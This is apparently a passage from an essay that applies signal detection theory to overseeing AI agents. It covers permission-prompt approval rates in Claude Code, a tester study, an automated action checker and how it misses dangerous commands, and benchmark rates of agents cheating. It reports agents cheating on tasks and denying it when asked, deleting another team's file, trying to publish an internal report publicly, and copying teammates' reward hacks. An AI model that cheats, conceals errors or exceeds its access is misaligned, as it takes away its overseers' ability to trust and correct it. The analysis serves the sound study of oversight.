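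Awareness may not achieve much anyway, since Peters and Scharlau's call for caution hardly helped people reject bad advice. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), notes that research finds both excessive acceptance and excessive rejection of algorithms, whereas the Act mentions only excessive acceptance.

Vicente and Matute observe that current laws don't define adequate supervision. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the resulting choice between checklists and experiments for anyone who has to check compliance. A checklist is cheap but may not detect ineffective oversight. It can confirm that a reviewer has an off switch and a training certificate, but it can't estimate how many errors the reviewer stops. That requires experiments with real overseers, which are expensive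 and have to cover many settings.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers some of the same problems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It lists assumptions it considers mistaken, each with an example. The last column of the table puts these assumptions in signal detection terms.

| Mistaken assumption | EDPS's example | What happens to the veto |
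|---|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | The base rate rises without warning |
| The system will hand over unusual cases | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks | The reviewer never sees the case |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong | Sensitivity falls or the criterion moves |
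| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Durham police often followed a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending | The approval adds no evidence |
| The person has the authority to decide | Advisers to the UK exams regulator couldn't change its 2020 grading algorithm | A detected error goes ahead anyway |
| A person and a machine work better together | Pilots struggled to override the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic controls | The pair can do worse than the better of the two alone |

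The row on authority covers a factor that experiments usually leave out, because their participants can press "reject" without consequences. A reviewer who notices 84% of errors but objects to only half of those has a hit rate of 42%. EDPS suggests that reviewers hesitate to object partly because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

The Durham example is weaker because officers who often followed the tool may have deferred to it, or may have agreed with it because it was often right. Figures on AI agents are ambiguous in the same way.

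### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before taking most steps that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

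Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. They may well do so, but very different reviewers could produce the same rate. In each row of this invented example, the reviewer rejects about 30 of 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Wrong requests | Wrong requests rejected | Right requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 30 | 30 | 0 |
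| d′ of 3 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| d′ of 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| Rejects at random | 100 | 3 | 27 |

All four approve 97% of requests, but they let through between zero and 97 wrong ones. Nobody could tell them apart by approval rate without also knowing how many requests were wrong. Similarly, a rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful or that the agent improved.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which shows they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the base rate of unwanted plans is probably much higher than that of dangerous commands.

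To measure hits directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew the company was evaluating them but not on what. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. A software checker, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

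Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement. The commands were clearly dangerous, so many of the misses probably happened because testers had stopped reading.

The study gives no false veto rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′. If they rejected 3% of harmless requests, the same share that ordinary users reject overall, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 1%, it would be about 1.2. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they lost nothing if a file was destroyed. An ideal reviewer with nothing to lose approves almost everything, so people guarding their own work may do better.

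The overlap between the testers and the software is informative despite these problems.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Software allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed were evidently harder for people to catch too, which would be expected if both relied on much the same evidence. Adding the testers' vetoes to the software's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

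Many approval requests never reach a person. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Users who tire of the requests can therefore remove their veto entirely, which is presumably harder for a missile crew to do.

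### How often there is something to catch

We need a base rate to work out what a good reviewer should achieve. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using.

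The table treats the measured rates as base rates for an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers a false veto as bad as a miss. Each row describes 1,000 runs.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Share of cheating caught | Cheating runs that get through | Honest runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 28% | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 41% | 47 | 12 |
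| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 85% | 79 | 80 |

The reviewer catches a smaller share of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra than from any other system, yet Astra also has the fewest undetected cases. So the share caught is again a poor guide to which system is safest.

These figures are illustrative. Faisal reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Over that range, the ideal reviewer's hit rate goes from 11% to 41%. Cheating rates in normal use could be much lower. Although Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, a test of cheating has to include an opportunity to cheat, and much everyday work may offer none.

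The rates also apply to whole runs, whereas Claude Code's requests concern single steps. Suppose a run involves 50 requests and a cheating agent does only one thing wrong. A rate of 0.8% per run becomes 0.016% per request, and the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 would catch fewer than one wrong step in 2,000. The Patriot's error rate changed just as dramatically depending on whether it was counted per flight or per engagement. This suggests reviewing larger units of an agent's work, such as a plan or a finished piece, where errors are more common and the reviewer has more evidence. But if the reviewer waits for the finished work, the damage may already be done.

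### Where the reviewer has an easier job than a missile crew

Much of that damage can be undone. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving AI agents. About 79% describe no real damage or a loss that the user could recover, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, an AI model rated their severity, and people may be more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. Still, unlike the death of an aircraft's crew, the loss of a file can often be reversed if the programmer keeps backups.

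If an action is reversible, a reviewer who finds the error later can still stop most of the harm. Suppose approval stops 14% of wrong actions and an inspection at the end of the day catches half of the rest. Together they stop or catch 57%. The inspection can't undo a payment to a criminal or the leak of a secret, so approval matters most for actions like these. Anthropic describes an example from its own offices. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the software checker blocked the attempt. Deleting the report after publication would not have recalled any copies.

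False vetoes also do less harm here than in missile defense. A missile crew that wrongly holds fire may let a warhead through, while an agent that meets a wrongful refusal can usually find another way to do the job. The ideal reviewer should therefore veto more readily. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, if a wrong action were 100 times as bad as a false veto, the ideal reviewer in the table would catch 81% of cheating instead of 8%, and would stop about 13% of honest runs. Stopping that many honest runs might be reasonable when an agent is changing a hospital's database, but it would be absurd when the agent is correcting typing errors.

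The reviewer can also usually take longer than an operator facing an incoming missile, because an agent can wait ten minutes while someone reads its plan. The pressure to hurry is commercial. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the software checker completed about 25% more code changes. A company that wants those gains has a reason to keep reviews short, just as a commander who wants more targets does.

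Software can also examine every action before a person sees any of them. In Anthropic's checker, a fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the actions the filter flagged. The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for d′ and c to Anthropic's figures.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
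| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The slower stage makes the checker better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, but it also raises the threshold for blocking, so the checker misses more dangerous actions than the filter alone. With both stages, the checker is still about 200 times as likely to block a dangerous action as a harmless one. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true value could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

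Results from real use also favor the checker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. These results are harder to interpret because people chose which mode to use and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

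Anthropic doesn't regard the checker as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. After the checker repeatedly blocks actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a form of selective review, in which a person sees the cases most likely to contain an error. The person also gets fewer requests, which may lessen the decline that the testers showed.

### Errors that look right

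In other respects, the reviewer of an AI system has a harder job. Radar software that mistakes a jet for a missile gives no argument for its answer, but a language model can explain a wrong answer fluently and in detail. *How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026) used signal detection theory to study this problem with AI models as the overseers. An elaborate account of the work could lower the overseer's d′ by making flawed work look sound, or it could shift the overseer's criterion, meaning how suspicious it is. The main finding, as the title indicates, concerns the criterion, so better instructions might help.

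Anthropic avoids part of the problem by hiding the agent's explanations from its checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. In tests, the checker did worse when it also received the agent's text and tool results. A human reviewer could similarly look at what a command would do before reading the agent's reason for running it.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment does not always improve oversight. In a 2026 experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, requiring physicians to do this did not make their oversight more effective. The results suggest that malfunctions may be hard for individual physicians to detect, and that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find them because they can monitor many cases at once. The experimenters caution that the method still needs testing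 in realistic settings, where doctors have several tasks and more information about the patient.

Concealment is a more serious problem. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Asking an agent whether it has done anything wrong therefore gives the reviewer little evidence, and may do harm if the reviewer finds a denial reassuring.

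A model that hides its errors moves the curve for wrong actions closer to the curve for right ones. Suppose concealment cuts the reviewer's d′ from 2 to 1 for an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs. If approving a wrong action and vetoing a right one are equally bad, the ideal reviewer's hit rate falls from 28% to 0.4%, because the remaining evidence is almost never strong enough to justify a veto. Records that the agent can't alter, such as a log of the commands it actually ran, would help keep the curves apart.

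The base rate can also jump when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

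Suppose a reviewer has learned to expect the lower figure and uses the ideal criterion for a base rate of 2%. With a d′ of 2 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the reviewer would catch 17% of cheating. If the rate rose to 44% and the reviewer didn't notice, the hit rate would stay at 17%, and about 364 cases of cheating in every 1,000 pieces of work would get through. A reviewer who knew about the change and adjusted the criterion would catch 81% and let through about 84.

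Correctly rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, because they had still seen how it worked. A missile crew saves the aircraft by stopping a wrong engagement, but a person who rejects an agent's cheat may also have to keep the rejected work away from the other agents.
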